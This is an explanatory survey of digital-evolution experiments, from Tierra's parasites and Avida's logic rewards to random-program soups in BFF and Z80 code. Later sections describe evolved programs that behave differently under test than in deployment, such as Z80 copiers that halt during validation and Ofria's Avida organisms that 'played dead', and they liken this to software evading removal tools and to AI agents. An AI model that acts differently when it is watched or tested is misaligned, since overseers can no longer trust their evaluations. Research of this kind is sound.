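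The ecological words are easier to justify, because ecologists define a parasite by its effect on its host, not by its intentions. Calling 45aaa a parasite also led Ray to look for population cycles and an effect on diversity, and he found both. Still, he was an ecologist studying his own creation, and he admitted that "what we see is what we know". Someone with different training might have noticed different things.

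The program 27aab harmed others around it even though it had no motives. None of the programs in Tierra had a desire to survive, but they evolved features that an engineer would call defences, and then ways around those defences. Software under selection can therefore act as if it wants to survive without having that desire, at least when its opponents are other programs of about the same size. Tierra did not test whether such programs could evade a person. Only the reaper killed programs, and it was a fixed procedure that always left most of the population alive.

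### Shorter programs and an unrolled loop

Besides exploiting other programs, programs also evolved to reproduce faster by copying themselves more efficiently. In runs that favoured short programs, the smallest self-copying program had 22 instructions. It needed 146 steps to make its first copy, while the ancestor needed 839. This 5.75-fold improvement evolved in a few hours of real time. Other runs with identical settings got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray let them continue.

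The rate of improvement depended on the mutation rate. Programs shrank fastest when mutation affected one in four of them per generation. When it affected half or all of them, the population often died out. This is roughly what we would expect from Eigen's work on copying errors.

Ray found a more intricate improvement in a program called 72etq, which was present at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. After copying each instruction, the ancestor's copying routine has to check whether it has finished and jump back to the start. The routine in 72etq copies three instructions before it jumps back, a technique that human programmers also use and call unrolling the loop. Ray remarked that no sober programmer would have written the code in such a muddled way, but it reduced the number of steps per instruction copied from ten to six.

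Copying each instruction would have taken only five steps without a second change. Ray had set each program's processor time in proportion to the memory it occupied, so that length would bring no advantage in itself. The genome of 72etq is only 36 instructions long, but the program doubles its measured length before it claims memory for its offspring. The offspring therefore occupies 72 places, half of which it doesn't need, and receives twice as much processor time as its genome would justify. Doubling the length would also have made the routine copy twice as many instructions as it should, but the evolved routine subtracts two from the count for each instruction it copies. Ray's rule relied on the memory a program had claimed, which was a good guide to the length of its genome until selection began to favor programs that claimed more than they needed.

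Unrolled loops also evolved in four of eight runs when Ray later tried a different instruction set, in which the part of the routine that needs repeating is shorter. He had also noticed that runs ending with longer programs were not necessarily stuck at an inferior solution. In that instruction set, a program of 43 instructions took 3.3 steps to copy each instruction, while several programs of 23 instructions took about five. The shorter programs still finished a whole copy sooner.

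Much of the time, however, little changed. In the long runs that Ray studied most thoroughly, which lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, Tierra treated short and long programs equally. Programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated at first, for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs roughly 400 to 800 instructions long then took over within one or two million executed instructions. These later populations also had long stable periods, separated by chaotic ones in which many programs could reproduce but sometimes none had offspring of its own length. Ray never saw them move to a substantially different range of sizes. He called Tierra's evolution open-ended, which later researchers disputed. He thought one obstacle to greater complexity was that a short, fast copier was so hard to beat.

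### How far Ray's choices produced the result

Ray set no goal for his programs, but he did decide what they could do to each other. Taylor and Hallam, in *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*, argue that the parasites are less surprising given that a jump in Tierra can land in a neighbour's code as easily as in the program's own. They cite Jakob Skipper, whose system Computer Zoo also produced parasites, and who concluded that the ability to run another program's code seemed essential to parasites. The mathematical biologist Robert May had a similar worry that researchers using this whole approach might be building their conclusions into the program without noticing.

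The ancestor's design also made it a convenient host for parasites. A single flipped bit is enough to make 45aaa because Ray happened to label the copying routine 1100 and the end of the program 1110. Had the labels differed in two places, this route to a parasite would have needed two changes. The ancestor also had a separate copying routine that any program could call by its label, and the routine left the calling program's registers in good order. Ray wrote the ancestor for debugging and had not planned any of this with parasites in mind.

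Parasites did not depend on the exact details of the instruction set, however. In 1992 Ray added three new instruction sets to Tierra, two of them proposed by other researchers, and ran all four with versions of the same ancestor. Parasites appeared with every set, though they tended to die out once programs had become very compact. In the best runs, programs shrank to 28% of the ancestor's length with one set but only to 57% with another. Evolution was gradual with two of the sets but came in sudden jumps with a third. Ray considered the differences between the sets subtle and could not tell which of them were responsible for the varied results. All four sets let programs run each other's code, so the comparison does not resolve Taylor and Hallam's objection.

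Taylor and Hallam took a more direct approach and built Cosmos, a system in which programs cannot run each other's code and must collect the energy they use. Its first runs gave somewhat different results from Tierra's, as they had expected. They also changed how programs die, because they thought Tierra's reaper was too restrictive. A replicating program can spread by living longer, copying more accurately or copying faster. In Tierra, the reaper largely determines how long programs live and Ray's settings determine how accurately they copy, so a program can gain an advantage mainly by copying faster. Most of the detailed work on parasites also came from runs that gave every program an equal slice of time, where being short is a particular advantage.

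Ray's experiments show that parasites can evolve within a few million instructions from an ancestor that only copied itself, if programs can run each other's code and gain by being short, but not that parasites will evolve wherever programs copy themselves. They also show that selection can produce programs that exploit rules that looked harmless to the person who wrote them. Ray had allowed every program to run its neighbours' code and to claim more memory than it needed, so 45aaa and 72etq did not have to break any rules. He reports no program that overcame the one firm prohibition, which was on writing to memory that belonged to another program.

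## Avida: controlled experiments with rewards and parasites

Ray could show that parasites evolved in Tierra, but he had trouble isolating the causes. In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built another digital world, Avida, at the California Institute of Technology. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a tool made specifically for science that lets users collect detailed data on evolving populations.

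### Protected memory, a grid and rewards

Each organism in Avida has its own processor and its own region of memory, which by default no other organism can read, write to or execute. A flipped bit therefore cannot produce the kind of parasite that appeared on the first night Tierra ran, and experimenters who want parasites have to add them.

The organisms live on a grid, one to a cell. In the best-known experiments, an offspring goes into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, chosen at random, and replaces any organism already there. An organism lasts until an offspring replaces it, with no reaper queue to remove it sooner, so organisms that reproduce sooner than their neighbours are more likely to leave descendants. In other experiments, offspring can land anywhere on the grid.

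Avida can also give an organism extra processor time for doing logic. The organism reads in numbers that are 32 bits long, manipulates them and outputs a result. If all 32 bits match the correct answer for a function that the experimenter has chosen to reward, the organism's processor speeds up. Its language has 26 instructions, and only one of them, NAND, is a logic operation. NAND compares two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. An organism can build every other logic function by stringing NANDs together, and the standard rewards rise with the number it needs:

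| Functions | Fewest NANDs needed | Processor speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", gives 1 wherever the two numbers agree and 0 wherever they differ. An organism gets each reward only once in its life, but the rewards for different functions multiply together. An organism that performs all nine functions runs 2^25 (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. The rewards depend only on the output, so the experimenter chooses which functions to reward but not how organisms compute them. Without rewards, the organisms compete only on how efficiently they copy themselves (*Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, 2024), much as in Tierra.

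These features make controlled experiments possible. A researcher can start 50 populations from the same ancestor and give each a different seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, so that they differ only by chance. If another 50 live under one changed rule and do much better or worse, the rule is very probably the cause. Using the same seed twice repeats a run exactly, including every mutation, which is impossible with bacteria. A researcher can therefore repeat a run up to its halfway point, change one thing and see how the rest differs from the original.

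### Evolving the hardest function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how random mutation and selection could produce something with as many interdependent parts as an eye, an old difficulty for Darwin's theory. Their example of a complex feature was EQU, a logic function that compares two numbers bit by bit to see where they match. The shortest program they could write for it had 19 instructions.

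Each population began as 3,600 copies of an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. The ancestor performed no logic function, and no single mutation could give it one. Copying produced a little over one mutation for every five offspring. Each run lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was. With only EQU rewarded, an organism gains nothing from having half the machinery for it, so selection doesn't preserve that half. Someone who wanted only EQU might well have chosen these rewards. Lenski and colleagues had expected EQU to evolve less often under them, but a designer without a background in evolution might not have.

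The populations that failed to evolve EQU tried more genomes than the successful ones, an average of 21.5 million different genomes against 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to stay shorter and their generations faster. The successful populations therefore did not find EQU simply by trying enough programs. The comparison does not show that EQU is impossible without the smaller rewards. If the true success rate were 5%, 50 runs would still have about an 8% chance of producing no successes.

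Lenski and colleagues also tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in each case, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. So evolving EQU required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

Because Avida keeps complete records, the researchers could trace one lineage through every mutation from the ancestor to the first organism that performed EQU. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, but two cut it by more than half. One of these was step 110, which destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and the next mutation in the line produced EQU.

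The harmful mutation might have contributed nothing to EQU and survived only because a useful mutation appeared in the same genome. To find out, the researchers reversed step 110 in the first organism with EQU. EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been necessary. They repeated the test across all 23 successful populations. In five, the step just before EQU had been harmful when it appeared, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. An observer looking for signs of progress in these populations would have had no reason to single out the impaired organisms that were about to give rise to EQU.

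The routes were also much longer than necessary. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough to add EQU to the ancestor, but the actual lineages took between 51 and 721 steps. In the lineage that took 111 steps, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. When the researchers disabled them one at a time, the loss of any of 35 destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also used for simpler functions. In another population this test found only 17 essential instructions, two fewer than in the best human program, but the test undercounted because the evolved program had partial backups for some of the instructions it used. An engineer who inspected evolved software this way would underestimate how much of it was involved in a given behaviour.

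Some of the raw material for evolution comes from copying errors that duplicate a stretch of code. *Gene duplications potentiate adaptive evolution of complex traits* (Zaman, 2026) compared organisms that could gain duplicated code with others that gained random or empty code. For simple functions, extra room alone sped up evolution. Complex functions arose disproportionately from duplicated code that was already doing something, and seldom in organisms given only more room, so genome size does not explain them.

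Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from other useful functions. They answered that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that their experiment rewarding only EQU confirmed it. The answer is fair, but it limits what the result implies about software outside Avida, where nobody has arranged the rewards. If a program leaves more copies each time it gets slightly better at evading a removal tool, selection can improve its evasion gradually. If it needs five changes before it can run on a new kind of machine, and the first four are useless, selection can't favor those four, as in the populations that never evolved EQU.

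### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida to test whether the fastest copier always wins. They founded two populations from each of 40 different ancestors and kept conditions identical, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common organism at the low mutation rate ended up copying itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common organism at the high rate. The researchers then made the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower organism won once the mutation rate was high enough.

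The reason is that a mutation can ruin a fast copier's offspring. Suppose A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B, but 80% of possible mutations kill A's offspring and only 30% kill B's, while the rest have no effect. If offspring have U mutations each on average, a fraction e^(−0.8U) of A's offspring and e^(−0.3U) of B's work. When U is 0.2, A produces about 1.28 working copies in the time B produces 0.94. When U is 2, A produces 0.30 and B 0.55. B produces more working copies than A when U exceeds ln(1.5) / 0.5, or about 0.8.

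*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains the result with a picture of two hills whose height represents fitness. A sits on a tall, steep hill, so at a high mutation rate most of its descendants are far down the sides. B sits on a lower hill with a flat top, so its descendants stay near the summit. Biologists therefore call the effect "survival of the flattest".

Anyone who predicted the winner from copying speed alone would have been wrong at high mutation rates. The slower organism did not have a general advantage, because it lost to the same rival when mutations were rare. The effect also occurs outside Avida. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) confirmed it with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus.

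*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that survival of the flattest is consistent with survival of the fittest, despite its name. Fitness depends on tolerance of mutations as well as copying speed, and at high mutation rates tolerance can matter more. Ordinary computers copy programs almost perfectly, so speed would normally determine which programs prevail on them.

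### How parasites made their hosts more complex

Researchers set up Avida so that a parasite is a self-copying program that lives inside a host and runs on the host's processor time. It can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic functions. In the experiments reported in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), a parasite took 80% of its host's processor time. This was much harsher than in Tierra, where parasites ran on their own time and harmed hosts only by crowding them.

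Zaman and colleagues removed the increasing rewards. A host had to perform some function to get the resources it needed to reproduce, but it got no more for a hard function than for an easy one. At first, the hosts and parasites could perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations that evolved with parasites and in none of the 50 that evolved without them.

The hosts under attack became more complex, although losing most of their processor time might have been expected to make them simpler and quicker. A host that switches from NOT to another function escapes parasites that perform only NOT, but this alone doesn't explain the added complexity. The first new function was nearly always NAND, which is no more complex than NOT, and hosts could have kept switching between the two indefinitely as the parasites followed them. A difficult function doesn't protect a host in itself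 either, since a parasite that performs EQU can infect any host that performs EQU, while one that performs only NOT cannot.

Parasites kept old functions and often accumulated four or five each, while most hosts performed only one at a time. A host that went back to an old function therefore met parasites that could still infect it. Only functions that few parasites performed yet remained safe, and these were usually harder. Zaman and colleagues call this accumulation a "memory", though it consists only of functions that parasites had not lost while hosts that performed them were still around.

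The researchers tested this explanation by changing what the parasites could do:

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| Evolved together with the hosts | Highest |
| Removed halfway through the run | Fell, but remained above that of hosts without parasites |
| Fixed in the proportions recorded halfway through an earlier run | Intermediate |
| Varied as they had in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | Intermediate |
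| Matched against hosts one mutant at a time for 50 rounds | About the same as without parasites |
| None | Lowest |

The one-at-a-time contests rule out a simple exchange of defence and counter-defence as the cause. Those hosts and parasites also took turns overcoming each other, but there was no varied population in which old abilities could persist. The fixed and replayed parasites show that a varied or changing set of enemies is not enough for the full effect, because the parasites had to respond to the hosts they were facing.

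Hosts that evolved with parasites also became easier to change by mutation. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population and tried every possible change to a single instruction. Changes that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in those that had evolved without them. The hosts that had evolved with parasites also performed harder functions, but a difference remained when the researchers compared hosts that performed exactly the same functions. The experiment didn't reward hosts for being easy to change, but lineages that could escape parasites through one mutation were more likely to survive.

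A removal tool that its makers keep updating is somewhat like an evolving parasite, so the experiment suggests that updates could drive self-copying software to evolve more elaborate ways of avoiding detection than a fixed tool would. The comparison is loose because infected hosts in Avida could still reproduce, and new functions were only a few mutations away. The hosts could outlast the parasites, which died out in 12 of the 50 runs.

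### Changing rewards and parasites from the past

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) set up two environments with opposite rewards, so functions that sped up an organism in one slowed it down in the other. Some populations stayed in a single environment for about 30,000 generations, while others switched between the two about every 30 generations.

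The researchers then took the most common organism from each population and made every possible version of it with one or two changed instructions, over three million in all. They counted the versions that were perfectly suited to the opposite environment. The median was 1 for organisms from one of the constant environments and about 45,800 for organisms from the switching environment.

Lineages in the switching environment had many such mutants within reach before a switch happened, although the organisms could not anticipate a switch or even sense which environment they were in. This happened because lineages close to both solutions had done better than others in earlier switches. The median was only 16 in populations whose rewards changed at the same pace but at random, so change alone was not the cause, and the same changes had to recur. Alternating between two ways of removing unwanted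 software could conceivably create similar conditions if the software mutated enough.

When the mutation rate could evolve, it ended up about 125 times as high in the switching environment as in a constant one. The organisms with high mutation rates also did better in a new environment with 127 unfamiliar functions. To test whether the mutation rate was responsible, the researchers transferred the evolved rates to organisms from the earlier experiments, where the rate had been fixed, and the same differences appeared.

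Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, studied what happens when an old parasite returns. They saved parasites from communities in Avida, let the communities keep evolving after those parasites' lineages had died out, and then released each parasite into the later community. Each of the 748 runs had a control run with the same history but no release.

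Releasing parasites from the past lowered the number of host types by only 0.3% on average, but in about 1% of cases the effect was substantial, and the worst loss was 32%. Runs can diverge even without a release, so the researchers also compared pairs of runs in which they released nothing, and the largest loss there was 11%. Releasing a parasite from the present caused losses of up to 14%, which suggests that adding more parasites does not by itself explain the extreme cases.

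Even with complete records of every community, the researchers could not predict which releases would do the damage. Their best statistical model, which used features of the parasite and of the community it entered, explained 12% of the variation in how much diversity rose or fell. A designer who tested the practice by releasing a few parasites would probably have concluded that it was safe.

Testing a digital organism with only one set of inputs can miss some of its functions. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) describes a genome that performs OR when it receives one set of numbers and OR_N when it receives another, because the numbers affect which instructions run. Some Avida organisms have also evolved to behave differently when tested.

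### What Avida leaves out

The programs in these experiments are tiny. The first organisms to perform EQU had between 49 and 356 instructions, and the function can be written in a few symbols in an ordinary programming language. The populations are also small, with room for 2,500 to 22,500 organisms. *E. coli* bacteria in a single flask of a long-running experiment that Lenski started have an effective population of 30 million, according to *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024). A larger population tries more mutations in each generation, so Avida results may lead us to underestimate what selection can find, as well as to overestimate how easily it works elsewhere.

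People also chose the rewards and the rules of interaction. Parasites pushed hosts towards EQU in a world with nine available functions, each of which exposed a host to infection. In Strona and colleagues' version, a free-living organism could never evolve into a parasite. Kumawat and colleagues note that they set up their environments to prevent organisms from doing well in both, and that solutions may not lie so close together in other systems. Whether Avida can produce the abilities its users reward is a separate question from whether it would keep producing new ones in much longer runs.

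The organisms have no contact with anything outside Avida. They take in numbers, and their answers can affect only how fast they run and which organisms they can infect or be infected by. Their language has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message to another computer, so no mutation can produce one.

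## Experiments in which self-copying programs arise by chance

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, and Avida experiments usually start with a hand-written ancestor too. Other researchers have filled digital worlds with random code and waited to see whether a self-copying program, or copier, would arise by chance.

How long a self-copying program takes to arise by chance depends on how rare such programs are, and in Avida's language they are very rare. According to *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), no program of seven instructions copies itself, and only 914 of the 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions do, or about one in 230 million. The odds are better for longer programs, probably because the few instructions that matter can sit in more places. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 self-copying programs in a billion random programs of 15 instructions,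 or about one in 17 million. The odds also depend on the language, since self-copying programs would be easy to find if a single instruction copied the whole program.

### Coreworld and Amoeba

An early experiment was based on Core War, a game in which players write programs that try to crash each other in a shared memory. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) explains that this memory does not separate code from data, so a program can read, overwrite or run any instruction in it. In *Core-Evolution* (1989), Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues filled a similar memory with random instructions and added copying errors. Their world, later known as Coreworld, had 3,584 memory locations and ten kinds of instruction.

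Programs that people had designed, including entries for the game Core War, soon broke down in Coreworld. Purely random starts mostly settled into simple loops. More happened when the researchers also added an eight-instruction copier. Errors soon disabled it, but its remains kept copying single instructions around the memory. After about 100,000 updates, one such run had produced two large structures built mainly from MOV, which copies an instruction to another place, and SPL, which starts an extra instruction pointer. These two instructions filled more than a third of the memory. The structures withstood errors because many different mixtures of MOV and SPL kept working. However, they grew without making exact copies of themselves, and evolution in Coreworld eventually stalled. Coreworld is therefore at best a partial case of copiers arising by chance.

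Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories had clearer success in 1996 with a world called Amoeba. A New Scientist report, which Tyler (1996) quotes in the mailing-list post *Modelling of abiogenesis*, describes a memory of 1,000 slots, 700 of them holding random strings of up to 25 instructions. Some strings arose that could copy themselves into other slots. In a later version with 32 kinds of instruction, a random program needed nine essential instructions to copy itself on its own. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports copiers that needed only seven because they lived in colonies of about 200 and shared instruction pointers with their neighbours, so they didn't need the code for keeping their own. If each essential instruction has to be one particular choice out of 32, needing two fewer makes a copier about 1,000 times as likely to arise.

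### Joining, running and separating random programs

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported larger experiments. Their main language, BFF, has ten instructions and uses two markers, called heads, that point to places in memory. The instructions move the heads, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or repeat a stretch of code. A byte can have 256 values, and the system skips those that aren't instructions. Programs and data share the same memory, so a program can rewrite itself as it runs.

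Each run starts with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one 128-byte program. It runs each joined program until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the population. A few bytes also mutate at random. The system never scores, adds or removes programs. A program can become more common only if running it turns its partner into another copy.

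One copier that arose this way is a short loop that copies a byte into the partner's half, moves both heads and repeats. The heads move in opposite directions, so the copy comes out backwards. The copy still works because the original reads the same in both directions.

The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole population, since thousands of copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, in a few cases almost immediately. A takeover is fast once it starts, because 17 doublings turn one copy into 131,072. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared in epoch 2,355. It could not tolerate zeros, which then built up in the population until another family of copiers took over.

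These copiers might simply have been present in the random starting code, or mutation might have produced them. The researchers tested both possibilities with further sets of 1,000 runs:

| Starting population | Epochs | Runs in which copiers took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random plus one hand-written copier | 128 | 22% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

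Copiers took over in three of 1,000 short runs. If copiers in the starting code took over as often as the hand-written one did, then probably only about 14 of those populations contained a copier at the start, far too few to explain the 40%. Mutation wasn't necessary either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

Members of the same team have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that runs a program with random partners for five generations and checks whether most of its bytes survive. It can find a copier that dies out before taking over. With BFF running normally, they tested about 5 million programs to find a first copier. When they drew bytes entirely at random, they tested 29 million. Making half of the bytes instructions reduced this to 450,000,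 and a further adjustment that helped to line up the heads reduced it to 94,000.

Those figures come from replacing whole programs. When the researchers instead mutated programs at about the same rate as BFF does, finding a copier took between 0.5 and 1.9 million programs with the best mixture of bytes, still fewer than with BFF. It took at least 200 million when all bytes were equally likely. So random change produces copiers quickly only if someone has chosen favourable bytes, and interaction between programs is not especially effective at producing copiers. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, since a program cannot spread without interacting with others.

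### Languages with and without copiers

Self-copying programs also appeared in other languages. In a version of the Forth language, a single byte can copy itself into its partner program, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They also arose in the machine code of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080.

No self-copying programs arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then jumps or continues depending on the result. The shortest SUBLEQ copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write is 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allows a 25-byte copier, but none appeared in billions of executions from random starts. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, the chance of drawing them at random would be about one in 10^60, although some of them could probably vary. Copiers added by hand often took over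 quickly in both versions, so the obstacle was finding the first copier. The researchers think the length of the shortest copier matters a great deal, but they have no general theory of which languages will produce one.

### Copiers that also have to compute

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment by the Google team in which random programs could gain by solving problems. The team started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided them among 32 regions, and gave each region a formula to calculate, such as n + 1 or n³ + n² + n.

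Before a program could interact with a partner, the system ran it alone on three inputs, a step called validation. A program that gave three correct answers had a 100% chance of interacting, before any deduction for running time, and one that failed had a 30% chance. The system then joined the program to its partner, ran the pair and separated them, as in the earlier experiments. Unlike Avida, which gives successful organisms more time to run their copying code, this system gave them only more opportunities to copy. Self-copying programs soon overwrote programs that solved their problem but couldn't copy themselves.

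The first copiers to spread consisted of a pair of instructions, repeated 16 times, that wrote two bytes into the partner each time. This filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation, so the number of solved problems fell as these copiers spread. Copiers that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. An LDIR copier can copy with four bytes and use the rest for calculation. It also tolerates mutations better, so it took over even when there were no problems to solve, though rewards for solving arithmetic problems sped up the takeover. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, an 11-byte copying loop took over instead. Without problems to solve, this change was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

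Copying still interfered with the arithmetic. When the system copied the programs, they solved quadratic problems in over 96% of runs on average, compared with 50% to 60% when they had to copy themselves. Solving harder problems also depended on letting programs occasionally spread between regions, so that solutions to easy problems could serve as starting points, much as the rewarded simpler tasks did for EQU in Avida.

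### Halting during a test and copying afterwards

Cicala and colleagues also made running time costly. If a program passed validation after an average of k steps, its chance of interacting was

1 − C × k / 512

where C is the size of the penalty and 512 is the most steps a program could run. With C at its usual 0.3, a program that used all 512 steps had a 70% chance of interacting, and one that stopped after 25 had a 98.5% chance. Programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer.

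In a minority of runs, some programs halted during validation but kept running during interaction, where they could copy themselves. This was possible because the system stored the validation input, a number from 0 to 15, in a register called D, but always set D to zero for interaction. A program that halted only when D was not zero would therefore stop early for 15 of the 16 possible validation inputs and never during interaction.

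Other programs skipped only the copying. In two that the researchers took apart, the bytes of the LDIR instruction were normally read as part of a different instruction, so nothing was copied. If D was zero, the program jumped to a point one byte later, where the same bytes worked as LDIR. Skipping the copying saved 32 to 46 steps during validation. At the usual penalty, saving 46 steps raises the chance of interacting by less than three percentage points.

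Differences in how well the programs reproduce are enough to explain this split. A program that always halts before copying leaves no offspring, while one that always copies leaves offspring but wastes steps during validation, because the system discards whatever it writes into the empty partner space. A program that copies only when D is zero avoids the waste and loses almost nothing, so its descendants get more chances to interact. It doesn't need to know that validation is a test, and no part of it represents hiding anything from the researchers. Conditional halting was more common when the penalty was higher, as this explanation predicts, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

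Someone who examined such a program only during validation would see it calculate a formula and stop, without learning that it copies itself. The researchers did not penalise or try to prevent copying during validation, so the programs were not evading a ban. But a ban would have favoured the same difference in behaviour between the phases, provided that the programs could still copy themselves during interaction. Setting D to the same value in both phases would remove this cue, but a designer would have to notice it first.

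### When stealing does not pay

Selection for copying can also limit some kinds of harm. In *Tapes Together Strong* (September 2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues gave 16,384 random Z80 programs a limited supply of energy. Each program received 24 units per epoch and used one for each instruction. The two programs in a pair ran at the same time, and the one with more energy was more likely to execute the next instruction. An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner, but a fifth of it was lost in the transfer.

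Copiers evolved, and stealing stayed rare even though partners met at random and programs could not remember earlier encounters. This is partly because a thief can run out of energy before it finishes copying itself. Suppose copying takes 11 operations and the thief steals 16 units of energy with each. Each operation then uses 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.2 units of the pair's energy, so the whole copy uses about 46 of the 48 units the pair starts with. If the thief steals 32 units each time, the copy would need about 81 units, so it fails. In a test without mutation, stealing fell sharply when the researchers raised the amount stolen per operation from 16 to 32 units.

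Other results fit this explanation less well. When the researchers made STEAL easier to evolve, thieves averaged 11% of the population when each theft took 4 units and 30% when it took 64. Reducing the loss from 75% to 5% made little difference. Jha and colleagues think it also matters that programs can evolve the timing of their copying. In a simplified model, thieves won if reproduction depended on the energy programs had after a theft, and non-thieves won if it depended on the energy they had before. Stealing also spread widely in one version of the Z80 world, where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units.

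The experiment is evidence that selection doesn't always favour harm, but even the programs that never stole reproduced by erasing their partners' code. Selection held back a kind of harm that also hurt the copier, but didn't protect the program being overwritten. Similarly, software that copied itself between computers might spread further if it left them running, because a crashed machine makes no more copies. It could still use the machines' processing power or read their owners' files.

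### Why ordinary computers are different

The experiments show that a self-copying program can arise without anyone writing it, but they give little reason to expect one to appear by accident on an ordinary computer. In BFF, a program can overwrite its partner, and the system later runs the result, so a loop that moves bytes is enough for reproduction. Greenbaum and Pargellis report in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* that Amoeba had no write protection either. An ordinary operating system gives each program its own memory and normally stops it from writing to another's. To reproduce there, a program would have to call on the system to create a file or start a new process, and something would have to run the copy. This takes more code than a loop, and SUBLEQ shows how much the length of the shortest copier can affect whether one arises.

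These worlds also tolerate errors. BFF skips bytes that are not instructions, and the Z80 experiments redirect any attempt to use memory outside the pair to an address inside it. This tolerance is how copiers could arise in real machine code even though random changes usually break ordinary programs. An operating system would normally end a program that tried to use memory not assigned to it. Rasmussen and colleagues noted that engineers also keep real computer memory free of noise.

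People can also write self-copying programs on purpose, so these barriers mainly protect against ones that arise by chance. The barriers are also weaker where one program's output becomes another's instructions. Jha and colleagues compare the open memory in their world to the prompts and surrounding tools that AI agents share, but they note that many systems restrict access to an agent's internal state. They have not tested how their results would change if programs could keep part of their memory private.

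## Researchers' reports of evolution defeating their intentions

Digital organisms had behaved differently under test before the Z80 programs that halted early during validation. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, described one case to a journalist in 2005. It became widely known through *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, for which Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic asked researchers on mailing lists for stories of evolution surprising them. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. The collection came out in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published it in 2020. The contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

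The editors sorted the anecdotes into four groups. In the first, a misspecified fitness function let a score rise without producing the result the researcher wanted. In the second, evolved solutions exploited bugs in simulators or other software. The third contains legitimate solutions that nobody expected. For example, researchers searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground, which they thought impossible, and got a robot that walked on its elbows. The fourth contains results that resemble biology, including Tierra's parasites. Fewer than half of the 32 anecdotes belong to the first two groups, so many of them do not describe failures.

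### The Avida organisms that "played dead"

Ofria wanted to study how Avida organisms evolve to tolerate mutations, separately from the effect of rewards for performing functions, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

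Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They looked harmless in the test, but in the main environment, where the numbers varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded functions only some of the time. A mutant that performed a function half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the function afterwards. A mutant that always performed the function would have failed the test, and one that never did would have gained nothing.

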